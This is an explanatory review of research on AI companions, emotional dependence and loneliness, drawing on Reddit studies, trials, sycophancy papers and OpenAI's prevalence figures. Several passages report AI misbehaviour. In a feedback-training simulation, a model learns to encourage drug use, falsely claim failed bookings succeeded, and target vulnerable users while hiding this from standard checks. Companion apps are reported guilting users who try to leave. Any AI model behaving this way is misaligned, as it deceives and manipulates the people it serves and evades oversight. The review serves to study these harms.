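The Reddit community r/MyBoyfriendIsAI has more than 27,000 members. For *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected its 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and used a language model to classify them. In 10.2% of cases, the relationship had grown unintentionally out of ordinary use, such as solving a problem or writing a story together. In 6.5%, the person had been looking for a companion.

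The researchers conclude that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally", which is too strong because more than 80% of cases were classified as neither intentional nor accidental. Among the rest, about six in ten relationships began by accident, but people may be more inclined to describe an accidental start because it surprised them. The classification is also rough, since a second language model agreed with the first only moderately.

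The community is better evidence of how attached people can become. Members describe engagements, weddings and physical rings, and most seem well aware that they are talking to software. About 37% mention a relationship with ChatGPT, compared with 1.6% for Replika, whose users have their own forums. A quarter report a clear net benefit to their lives and 3% a net harm, while 9.5% acknowledge emotional dependency. These figures probably make the relationships look better than they are, because people who have left a companion have little reason to post there, and supportive members decide which posts appear at the top.

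### A month of daily conversations

The best experimental evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction in the internal activations of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding a multiple of it, λ, makes the model friendlier, and subtracting it makes the model colder:

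new activation = old activation + λ × relationship-seeking direction

The researchers made five versions, from λ = −1 to λ = +1, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to them. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model could see their earlier conversations.

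People who used a relationship-seeking version of a chatbot felt more attached to it than people who used a cold version. Their sadness when conversations ended was 6 percentage points higher, and their sense of being understood was 10 points higher. Reliance, which includes acting on the model's advice, rose by less than 3 points. Attachment was highest when the chatbot was moderately friendly, and too much friendliness put people off.

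Enjoyment then fell while attachment grew. People found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with the friendly versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the split between "liking" and "wanting" in addiction research, where people keep seeking something that pleases them less and less. The comparison is reasonable but preliminary, because most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and some of them may simply have been sorry to see a routine end.

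The trial bears on four of the usual explanations:

- **Anthropomorphism.** The friendly versions joked, expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences, and they also showed interest in the user. The package as a whole increased attachment, but the trial can't show which part did so. Human-like cues do not need to be sophisticated. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, retell the story of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Its creator's secretary knew that it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room.
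- **Self-disclosure.** Talking about personal matters raised reliance by nearly 9 points, about three times the effect of the model's friendliness. It also made people more comfortable sharing personal information, and this gap more than doubled over the month. A loop in which confiding leads to reliance and then to more confiding would fit these results, but nobody tested the loop itself.
- **Memory.** Access to earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. The argument that memory creates attachment is mostly inference: a shared history makes a companion harder to replace. Some members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI save descriptions of their companion's style so that they can restore it, and one was distraught when a glitch deleted a long conversation. Four weeks of short chats may be too little history for memory to matter much.
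- **Constant availability.** Everyone in the month-long trial had the same short daily session, so it shows nothing about being able to talk at three in the morning. The evidence here is what users say. A blogger whom Kirk and Gabriel's team quote fell in love with a chatbot that "will never get tired" and "will never ghost you".

### Agreement and warmth

A chatbot that takes the user's side is pleasant to talk to, and experimental evidence suggests that this makes people want to return. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who had used a sycophantic model trusted it more and said they were more likely to return than those who had used a less agreeable one. They were also less willing to repair a conflict with another person, possibly in part because the sycophantic replies mentioned that person less often. The title's claim about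 dependence goes beyond what the study measured, because participants only predicted whether they would return.

Sycophancy is common. A review, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), cites a comparison in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

Companion makers want warmth more than flattery, but the two may be hard to separate. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's answers in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing the facts, then trained five models on the results. The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

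Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with averages of 4.9 to 8.6 points across the four tests. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is closer to the results under the worst conditions. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. These conditions matter more here than the average does, because a sad person with a mistaken belief is a fairly ordinary user of a companion app.

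Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the damage.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset at nearly ten times the size and added a control that the earlier study lacked, training on ChatGPT's original answers with no change of tone. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after neutral training and after warm training.

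| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −9 neutral, −9 warm | −9 neutral, −6 warm | −3 neutral, −2 warm |
| General knowledge | −2 neutral, −6 warm | −5 neutral, −9 warm | −14 neutral, −5 warm |
| Medical questions | −2 neutral, −3 warm | −3 neutral, −4 warm | −10 neutral, −9 warm |

Neutral training caused most of the drop in scores, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests. This objection is strong for accuracy but weaker for honesty. In a second experiment, they trained the same models on questions that resembled the tests, with answers that were either warm throughout or adapted in tone to the subject. Most scores barely changed, but on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm versions' scores fell by 9 to 23 points and were lower than the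 adapted versions' scores for all three models.

Their sycophancy test is also weak evidence, because the models gave a non-sycophantic answer less than 7% of the time before any training and had little room to get worse. Warmth probably makes a model somewhat more likely to tell people what they want to hear, but by less than the *Nature* abstract suggests. Developers can also reduce the downside by choosing when a model should be warm.

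### What happens when users' approval is the goal

Companies sometimes train chatbots directly on users' reactions, as Chai did. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the possible effects of such training. They had Llama 3 8B, which had already been safety-trained, talk to users simulated by other language models, and each simulated user rated its replies. The researchers converted the ratings into thumbs up or thumbs down, trained the model to produce more of what got a thumbs up, and repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising.

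The researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble. In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. It also learned to claim that failed flight bookings had succeeded, to play down the risks when users asked whether to try something dangerous, and to agree with extreme political opinions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

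In those runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. For the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to identify these users and give them harmful replies, while treating everyone else properly. This strategy wins the most approval. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 approvals, and giving everyone encouragement earns two. A model that can tell the groups apart can earn all 100 by giving each group what it approves of.

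In the simulation, gameable users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, so the people most at risk of dependence were the ones the model treated worst. The model still targeted these users when the researchers removed the hints about gullibility.

This behavior was also hard to prevent or detect. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but the booking assistant then learned to talk users out of travelling instead of lying to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly detected the change.

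The experiment involved no real people, so it demonstrates an incentive to manipulate users but doesn't estimate how often companions do it. The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 looks like a milder case of the same problem with real users. Tuning increased use at Chai and Meta, but the claim that it also deepens attachment is still an inference.

### What companions say when people try to leave

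About one in eight conversations with a modern AI companion includes a goodbye, and among long conversations the share can exceed half. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps and checked them for emotional pressure, such as "You're leaving already?" or a suggestion that the companion would suffer.

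The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no such replies, so a companion app can work without them.

De Freitas and colleagues think the replies exploit the moment when a user leaves, but the audit can't show that the companies intended them. A model playing a jealous boyfriend may produce a clingy goodbye because such characters talk that way in fiction. Chai has published the most explicit account of training for longer conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five, although its methods may have changed since 2023.

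Whatever their origin, the replies keep people in the chat longer. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a neutral reply, they stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, a ratio that is large partly because the comparison group left almost at once.

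Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after that message. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after the clingy goodbyes, but not why they stayed longer, and enjoyment explained neither. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many kept replying only to be polite, so a longer session is poor evidence of attachment. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app, so they may hurt the companies that use them.

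### What happens when a companion changes

Attachment is easiest to see when a company changes the product. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before answered "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let users who had joined before February go back to the old version.

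*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February of that year. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. There was no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update. Posts with mental health terms rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total.

Some of this was ordinary consumer anger, since people had paid for the feature. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321, far more than those about mental health. But some people were also grieving. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had labelled as sad, and in 40 of them the user linked the sadness to losing the companion itself.

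De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 101 people from Replika forums, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close relative. Such volunteers are likely to be among the most devoted users. In one experiment, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. They rated their mourning at 51 out of 100 if the companion turned cold, 39 if it turned cold but they could go back to the old version, and 8 if nothing changed. Another group imagined an improved companion that could also be in love with 600 other people. They agreed that the new version was more capable but still mourned the old one. These results support the team's argument that people grieve when they feel the companion is no longer the same individual, although the participants only imagined the loss and might react differently to a real one.

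OpenAI set off a similar reaction in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It soon restored the older model for paying users. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, who had lost access for a week, wrote that "it felt like my heart was ripped from my chest". About 17% of the community's top posts were about updates and loss. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites research that treats the GPT-5 launch, like the Replika update, as a natural experiment in losing a relationship. It also describes a study that found an immediate increase in expressions of grief, anxiety and suicidal thoughts on Reddit after 30 disruptions to companions on various platforms. This evidence all comes from people who chose to post, so the share of GPT-4o's users who grieved is unknown.

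### Are these real relationships?

In their essay on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues argue that developers need to rethink what it means for an AI system to serve its user, because a long relationship with the system changes the user's goals. Developers usually treat those goals as fixed and check whether the system meets them. Someone who asks a companion for comfort every evening may come to want more comfort and fewer evenings out, and a company that measures satisfaction would count this as success. Socioaffective alignment means serving people's goals while taking into account the system's influence on them.

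Kirk and Gabriel's team call the main danger "social reward hacking", in which an AI system uses social cues to obtain a short-term reward, such as a longer conversation or a better rating, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. The simulation by Williams and colleagues shows that this can happen without anyone intending it. Kirk and Gabriel's team also describe three conflicts within the user, but give no formula for resolving them: between present wishes and future interests, between accepting influence and choosing for oneself, and between the company of AI and the company of people.

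Others object to treating these bonds mainly as a hazard. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) starts from the view that a relationship with an AI can be genuinely meaningful to the user. He used language models to code 5,504 posts from eight Reddit communities. Two thirds of the posts about the writer's own bot contained emotional language, against 15% of those about bots in general. This is good evidence that people care about their companions, but it doesn't show that the bond is good for them. Only 45% of the posts were about the writer's own relationship, even though Fabes had weighted his search towards language about such relationships, so romance is less dominant in these forums than their reputation suggests.

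The two sides partly agree. The essay on socioaffective alignment also holds that the relationship is significant because of how the user perceives it, and that it hardly matters whether the AI feels anything in return. It grants that a well-designed companion could support autonomy by helping people become more of who they want to be. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, who has borderline personality disorder, describes something similar. The member finds talking to people exhausting, but says that talking to the companion is restful and leaves more energy for human friends.

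By contrast, participants in the month-long trial felt less understood as the weeks went by. But they had not chosen their chatbot and used it for a few minutes a day, so the result may not apply to someone who has spent a year with a companion they like. To find out, researchers would have to follow such people over time and ask whether they still endorse the relationship on reflection.

Even a bond that passes that test has a weakness that friendships between people do not, because a company can change the companion without the user's consent. The Replika users who valued their companions most had no say in the update that changed those companions.

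## What is emotional dependence on a chatbot, and how common is it?

Bengio and colleagues use a definition of emotional dependence that involves intense need and craving, submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. No published study seems to have counted the chatbot users who fit that whole description. OpenAI's 0.15% figure covers only users who show possible signs of heightened attachment.

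### A definition made for human relationships

The definition comes from Sirvent-Ruiz et al. (2022), who developed the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9). They tested this questionnaire on 762 people: 212 emotionally dependent people in a clinical group, 272 people with addictions who were not emotionally dependent, and 278 people from the general population. In all three groups, the answers fell into the same two clusters, submission and craving. Submission covers adapting to the other person, giving way to them and coming under their control. Craving covers an urgent need for the other person and disturbed states of mind.

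This work did not involve chatbots. The paper's keywords include "love addiction" and "romantic love", and the older inventory the team used as a check also measures dependence between people. *Emotional Dependence and Narcissism in Couple Relationships* describes the relevant part of that inventory as 24 statements rated from one to five, with a score of 2.45 as the threshold for dependence.

Craving is fairly easy to measure for chatbots, since a researcher can reword questions about a partner to ask whether the person feels distressed without the chatbot. Submission is harder to measure because a chatbot has no wishes to give way to, although a user may believe it does. Researchers have tended to measure only craving. For example, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, used only the craving items, reworded for a chatbot.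 After a week with ChatGPT, their participants averaged 1.45 on a scale from one to five, close to the minimum.

*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, did much the same with the craving part of a scale for close relationships. The researchers removed the romantic wording and had five experts check the new items. Experts can judge whether a question is clear and relevant, but not whether a high score means the same thing for an app as for a boyfriend. For example, a teenager may be upset at the thought of losing ChatGPT for a week because they need it to finish an essay.

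### What dependence looked like on Replika

Replika users' posts suggest that leaving out submission is a mistake. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analysed 582 posts containing words about mental health, written from 500 accounts on Replika's Reddit forum between June 2017 and April 2021. The study drew its categories from the posts rather than starting with a questionnaire. The main category was emotional dependence, an excessive attachment that people want to continue even when it distresses them.

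Many of these users felt that their Replika needed them. The app often told people that it was lonely and had missed them. One user felt guilty about not talking to their Replika enough and imagined her sitting by the phone. Another told their Replika that they planned to delete it, and it "began to cry". They deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt. A third blamed themselves for "raising" a depressed Replika but could not delete it because it was their best friend.

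Laestadius and colleagues call this role-taking, which means seeing things from the partner's side and sometimes putting the partner's supposed needs first. Role-taking occurs in dependent relationships between people, but the usual models of dependence on social media or the internet do not include it. It is the closest thing to submission in this research, and a scale that measures only craving would miss it.

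Most of the lonely users said loneliness had led them to Replika. Xie and Pentina interviewed 14 Replika users and also found that people could become attached to the chatbot when they were distressed and lacked human company. Some people on the forum benefited a great deal, and one suicidal user called Replika a "lifeline".

The forum study can't show how common dependence is. It found 218 posts with negative or potentially harmful experiences and 144 with positive ones, but the search terms included "depression", "panic attack" and "suicide", so the sample heavily overrepresents people in difficulty. Most posts also describe a single point in time, so the study couldn't trace how dependence developed.

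### Newer scales measure different things

Researchers have since written many questionnaires about dependence on AI. A review, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, counts at least seven for problematic chatbot use alone, each with only a few studies behind it. The questionnaires now in use cover quite different things:

- **The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale** has 11 items on preoccupation, loss of control and impaired functioning. Even its scoring is unclear, because the review gives four possible answers per item but a maximum total of 55, which would take five.
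- **The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale** has eight items on excessive trust, compulsive consultation and difficulty functioning without a chatbot, according to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*.
- **The Large Language Models Dependency Scale** has a section on relationships. Its items, listed in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026), include "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion".
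- **The Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory** grew out of 52 interviews. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), emotional reliance is one of its six dimensions, alongside others such as intimacy and seeking closeness.
- **A six-part measure** by Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, covers impaired control, distress, continued use, feeling understood, reliance on the companion to manage emotions, and less offline communication. They describe the result as nonclinical.

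A contented user could agree with every item about treating a chatbot as a companion, and a student who cannot write an essay without ChatGPT could score high on the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale without any emotional tie to the chatbot.

In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and compared how each study defined the problem with the questions it asked. Six studies defined it as psychological or emotional dependence, but only one of them used questions that mainly measured dependence. Four asked about addictive behaviour instead, and the remaining study's questions did not fit any single category.

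Researchers adapted many of the scales from questionnaires on smartphone, computer and social media use, and one study included seven items from a scale for fast food addiction. Dagnino and colleagues object that such scales tend to presuppose that problematic AI use has the same structure as gambling or gaming. They are right, because a questionnaire about tolerance and withdrawal can't show that a user's main problem is guilt about a Replika chatbot that seems lonely.

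### What ChatGPT conversations show

Conversation logs avoid some of the problems of questionnaires. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT had a language model check conversations for 25 emotional signs. Five were broad: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and potential dependence. If the model found one of these, it then looked for related details, such as whether the user expressed affection or ChatGPT used a pet name. The team ran about 36 million checks on more than 3 million conversations, and nobody read the conversations.

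The researchers focused on ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", people who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest senders of voice messages on at least one day. Power users showed every sign more often, and a few, such as pet names, more than twice as often.

Emotional conversations were unusual even among power users. The team looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. The typical user showed most of the signs in less than 1% of conversations. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The team ranked users separately for each sign, so the top tenth for pet names may not be the same people as the top tenth for seeking support. These were some of the heaviest voice users, so the signs are probably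 rarer among ChatGPT users in general.

Phang and colleagues also followed power users who were active on at least 14 days. Emotional signs stayed level or declined over time for most of them and increased for a small group. This counts against the idea that heavy use inevitably makes people more emotionally involved. The researchers could not tell why some users' signs increased, because they had no information about events in those users' lives.

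In November 2024 the team also surveyed users and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Only a minority of either group called ChatGPT a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to do so. Power users were also slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. The survey probably missed many of the people it was meant to reach, because it appeared on the ChatGPT website and the voice mode had launched only on mobile devices.

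Among the about 400 survey respondents who spoke mostly English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend also showed more emotional signs in their conversations, which suggests that the automated checks detect something real. According to the paper's abstract, very high use went with more self-reported dependence in both the platform data and an accompanying randomised trial. The trial supports this much better than the survey, because the survey found only small differences between power users and others.

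### What OpenAI's 0.15% means

OpenAI built on this work for its October 2025 estimates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a written guide that separates healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company reviews its definitions with outside experts, and a system then flags conversations that seem to match. The estimates cover three kinds of possible problem. The last column applies them to 700 million weekly users, the figure used in the International AI Safety Report's calculation.

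| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.05 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.05 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 490,000 |

The rows can't be added together because some people show more than one kind of sign. For suicide, the message figure covers more than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

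The 0.15% figure for emotional attachment is about one weekly user in 670. If those people send as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages shows signs of attachment. If they send five times as many, the share is about one in 25. Either way, most of their messages to ChatGPT would look ordinary. A weekly count can also include someone who had one bad evening and miss a dependent person who asked only about recipes that week.

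In the International AI Safety Report, the number 490,000 refers to users with possible psychosis or mania. Psychology Today's *The Emotional Implications of the AI Risk Report 2026* (2026) merged this number with a separate estimate, describing the 0.15% as "roughly 490,000 vulnerable individuals". But 490,000 would be 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users only if it had about 327 million, less than half the real number. The article also credits the 0.15% to researchers from OpenAI and MIT who analysed "nearly 40 million" interactions. This probably refers to Phang and colleagues' 36 million automated checks, but their paper does not contain the 0.15% estimate. The article also calls users' dependency "increasing", although OpenAI published one estimate and no trend.

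*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar mistake. It applies the 0.15% figure to severe distress that includes suicidal thoughts and delusions, and mentions emotionally attached users separately without a number. Two of OpenAI's three user figures are identical, which makes them easy to confuse.

### Why rare conditions are hard to count

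OpenAI warns that its estimates "may change materially", because small differences in method have a large effect when a problem is rare. An invented example shows why. Suppose that 0.15% of users really are dependent, and that a system has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of dependent users. Its specificity is 99.9%, meaning that it correctly ignores 99.9% of everyone else. Out of a million users:

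- 1,500 are dependent, and the system flags 1,200 of them.
- 998,500 are not dependent, and the system wrongly flags about 1,000 of them.

Only about 55% of the 2,200 flagged users are true cases, even though the system is wrong about just one in a thousand of the others. The flagged share would be 0.22%, almost half as high again as the true share. In general, if p is the true share of dependent users:

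flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The formula can also estimate the true share from the flagged share. If this invented system flags 0.15% of users, the true share is only 0.06%, or about 440,000 of 700 million users. A more cautious system might find only half of the true cases but wrongly flag one in 10,000 of the other users. If that system flagged 0.15%, the true share would be 0.28%, or nearly 2 million people.

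OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false positives to detect enough real cases, but it doesn't report its system's sensitivity or specificity. It reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were good, so this figure doesn't measure how accurately the system identifies attached users. Without a measure of accuracy, 1.05 million is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

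### Why surveys give much higher numbers

Surveys give far higher figures than OpenAI. According to Diel and colleagues, one survey of 1,000 chatbot users found that 76% had light to moderate dependence, about 500 times OpenAI's share. Another review, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, describes a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students in which 45.8% used chatbots and 8.3% reported heavy dependence. That would be 83 people if the percentage is of all the students, or 38 if it is only of the chatbot users. Both reviews cite a team led by a researcher named Zhang and may be describing the same survey, although Diel and colleagues call everyone in it a chatbot user.

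Neither percentage is comparable to the 0.15%, because a person can reach "light" dependence on a questionnaire by agreeing mildly with a few statements, while OpenAI looks for signs of attachment in what people write. Diel and colleagues also warn that questionnaires in this field have not been validated enough, and that some may not distinguish emotional dependence from practical reliance.

Another problem is that the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off, so it can show that one student is more dependent than another but not how many students are dependent. Researchers could choose a cut-off, as others did for dependence in relationships between people, but they would first need to find out which scores are associated with harm.

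There is even less evidence on companion apps. Dependence could well be more common on these apps than on ChatGPT, since many people use them for a relationship, but nobody has published a comparable measurement.

### Is it pathological, or an addiction?

Bengio and colleagues call the dependence "pathological". Sirvent-Ruiz et al., whose definition they use, regard some emotional interdependence as normal, and as pathological only if it causes excessive suffering to the person or to those close to them.

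Some chatbot users seem to meet that standard. Some people on the Replika forum stayed with a companion that made them anxious and guilty. Diel and colleagues also describe an analysis of forum posts about teenagers' use of Character.AI, which found signs of withdrawal, tolerance and relapse, along with lost sleep and worse schoolwork. These are familiar features of behavioural addictions. The posts are persuasive because the writers raised these problems without being prompted by a questionnaire.

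One argument against calling emotional dependence on a chatbot an addiction is that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, as Dagnino and colleagues point out. Heavy use is also not necessarily harmful, as the "fulfilled dependent" group in the companion survey illustrates. Fang and colleagues cite a similar finding that very involved players of online games fared better than lonely people who played casually.

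Dependence may also be a symptom of anxiety or depression. In a study of 3,843 adolescents that Diel and colleagues describe, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The teenagers appeared to be using chatbots to escape from their problems. This is useful evidence about which came first, though the researchers measured dependence with an adapted smartphone addiction scale.

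Laestadius and colleagues object on more practical grounds to treating dependence on a companion like other technology addictions, because someone who feels guilty about abandoning a companion has a different problem from someone who can't stop scrolling. They suggest that help should be more like help for people in unhealthy relationships, and should take into account that the chatbot may discourage the user from leaving. They also ask how to judge reliance on a chatbot when the user had few human connections to begin with.

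Bengio and colleagues use the word "pathological" to introduce OpenAI's 0.15% figure, but the figure doesn't support that description. The word does fairly describe some of the people in the forum studies. OpenAI's guide mentions harm to relationships and wellbeing, but chat messages alone reveal little about how much a person is suffering. A better estimate would require clinicians to interview a random sample of flagged and unflagged users, which only the companies that hold the conversations can easily arrange.

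## Does using a companion make people lonelier?

Talking to an AI companion can make people feel less lonely for a while. Randomised trials lasting two to four weeks have mostly found that a daily chat has little effect on loneliness. The claim that companions make people lonelier rests largely on comparisons between heavy and light users, but lonely people may choose to use chatbots more. Two studies that followed people for about a year give the claim some support, but they don't establish whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

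### Relief after a conversation

The main evidence that companions help comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues. They began with user reviews, which suggested that companion apps eased loneliness. Reviews are weak evidence because people who get nothing out of an app tend to delete it without reviewing it.

The experiments are more convincing. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), loneliness fell more after a chat with a companion than after watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as after a chat with a human stranger. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), also covers a week-long study in which a companion reduced loneliness. A marketing professor quoted by Schoenberger in the *Stanford Social Innovation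 Review* calls this the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

Someone can feel momentarily better after half an hour with a companion and still report at the end of the month that they often lack company. Most of the longer trials measure this more lasting kind of loneliness.

### Weeks of daily use

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished. The researchers measured loneliness with 20 questions and "social health" with another 18 on subjects such as friendship, family and belonging. The two groups did not differ significantly on either measure.

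The two groups did differ in how much they wanted company. After a week, the Replika group averaged 1.95 on a scale from one to five, against 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by the end. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a stronger wish to connect with other people. But participants were asked only whether they wanted support, company or someone to talk to at that moment, and someone who was missing Replika could have said yes.

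According to the abstract, it "may be cause for concern" that people who saw Replika as more human-like thought it had a bigger effect on their relationships. The full results are more encouraging, because these people mostly thought the effect was helpful (a correlation of 0.71 by the last day). Their social health scores showed no sign of a helpful or harmful effect.

The null result has two limitations. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, and ten minutes of chat a day could easily have a smaller effect. The researchers also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, for security reasons, but confiding in a companion is a large part of how people use one.

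UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a Canadian trial in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with the AI did no more to reduce loneliness than writing in the journal.

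The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, had expected the chatbot to be about as helpful as another student. According to Li's thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, the team also registered its plan in advance, so the researchers probably did not shape the result to fit their views. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* raises two objections. The students in the human pairs had met briefly face to face, which may have given them an advantage, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Neither objection explains why an AI designed as an ideal friend did no better than a one-sentence journal, unless the chatbot lacked that memory and it was crucial.

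In the largest trial, Kirk and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that friendly chatbots increased attachment over a month. They also measured depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness before and after, and combined the answers into two scores. The table compares the scores of people with friendly chatbots and people with cold ones, in standard deviations.

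| Score | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional health | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

The trial is strong evidence that a friendlier chatbot makes almost no difference to wellbeing over four weeks, because it had 2,028 participants and about 90% of them stayed to the end. It is weaker evidence about the effects of chatbots in general, since everyone in the trial had one.

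To roughly compare regular use with almost none, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later. People who had discussed personal matters every weekday ended the month with about the same emotional health as those who had a single session. People who had discussed government policy did slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but made people miss out on a benefit. This comparison is tentative because participants were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

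The same trial found short-term relief similar to what De Freitas and colleagues reported. Right after a conversation, people with friendly chatbots felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale than people with cold ones. That benefit shrank over the month and did not appear in the final scores.

### Why heavy users look lonelier

Box 2.6 of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised trial by Fang and colleagues for the link between heavy use and loneliness. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States and analysed the 981 who completed the four-week trial. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

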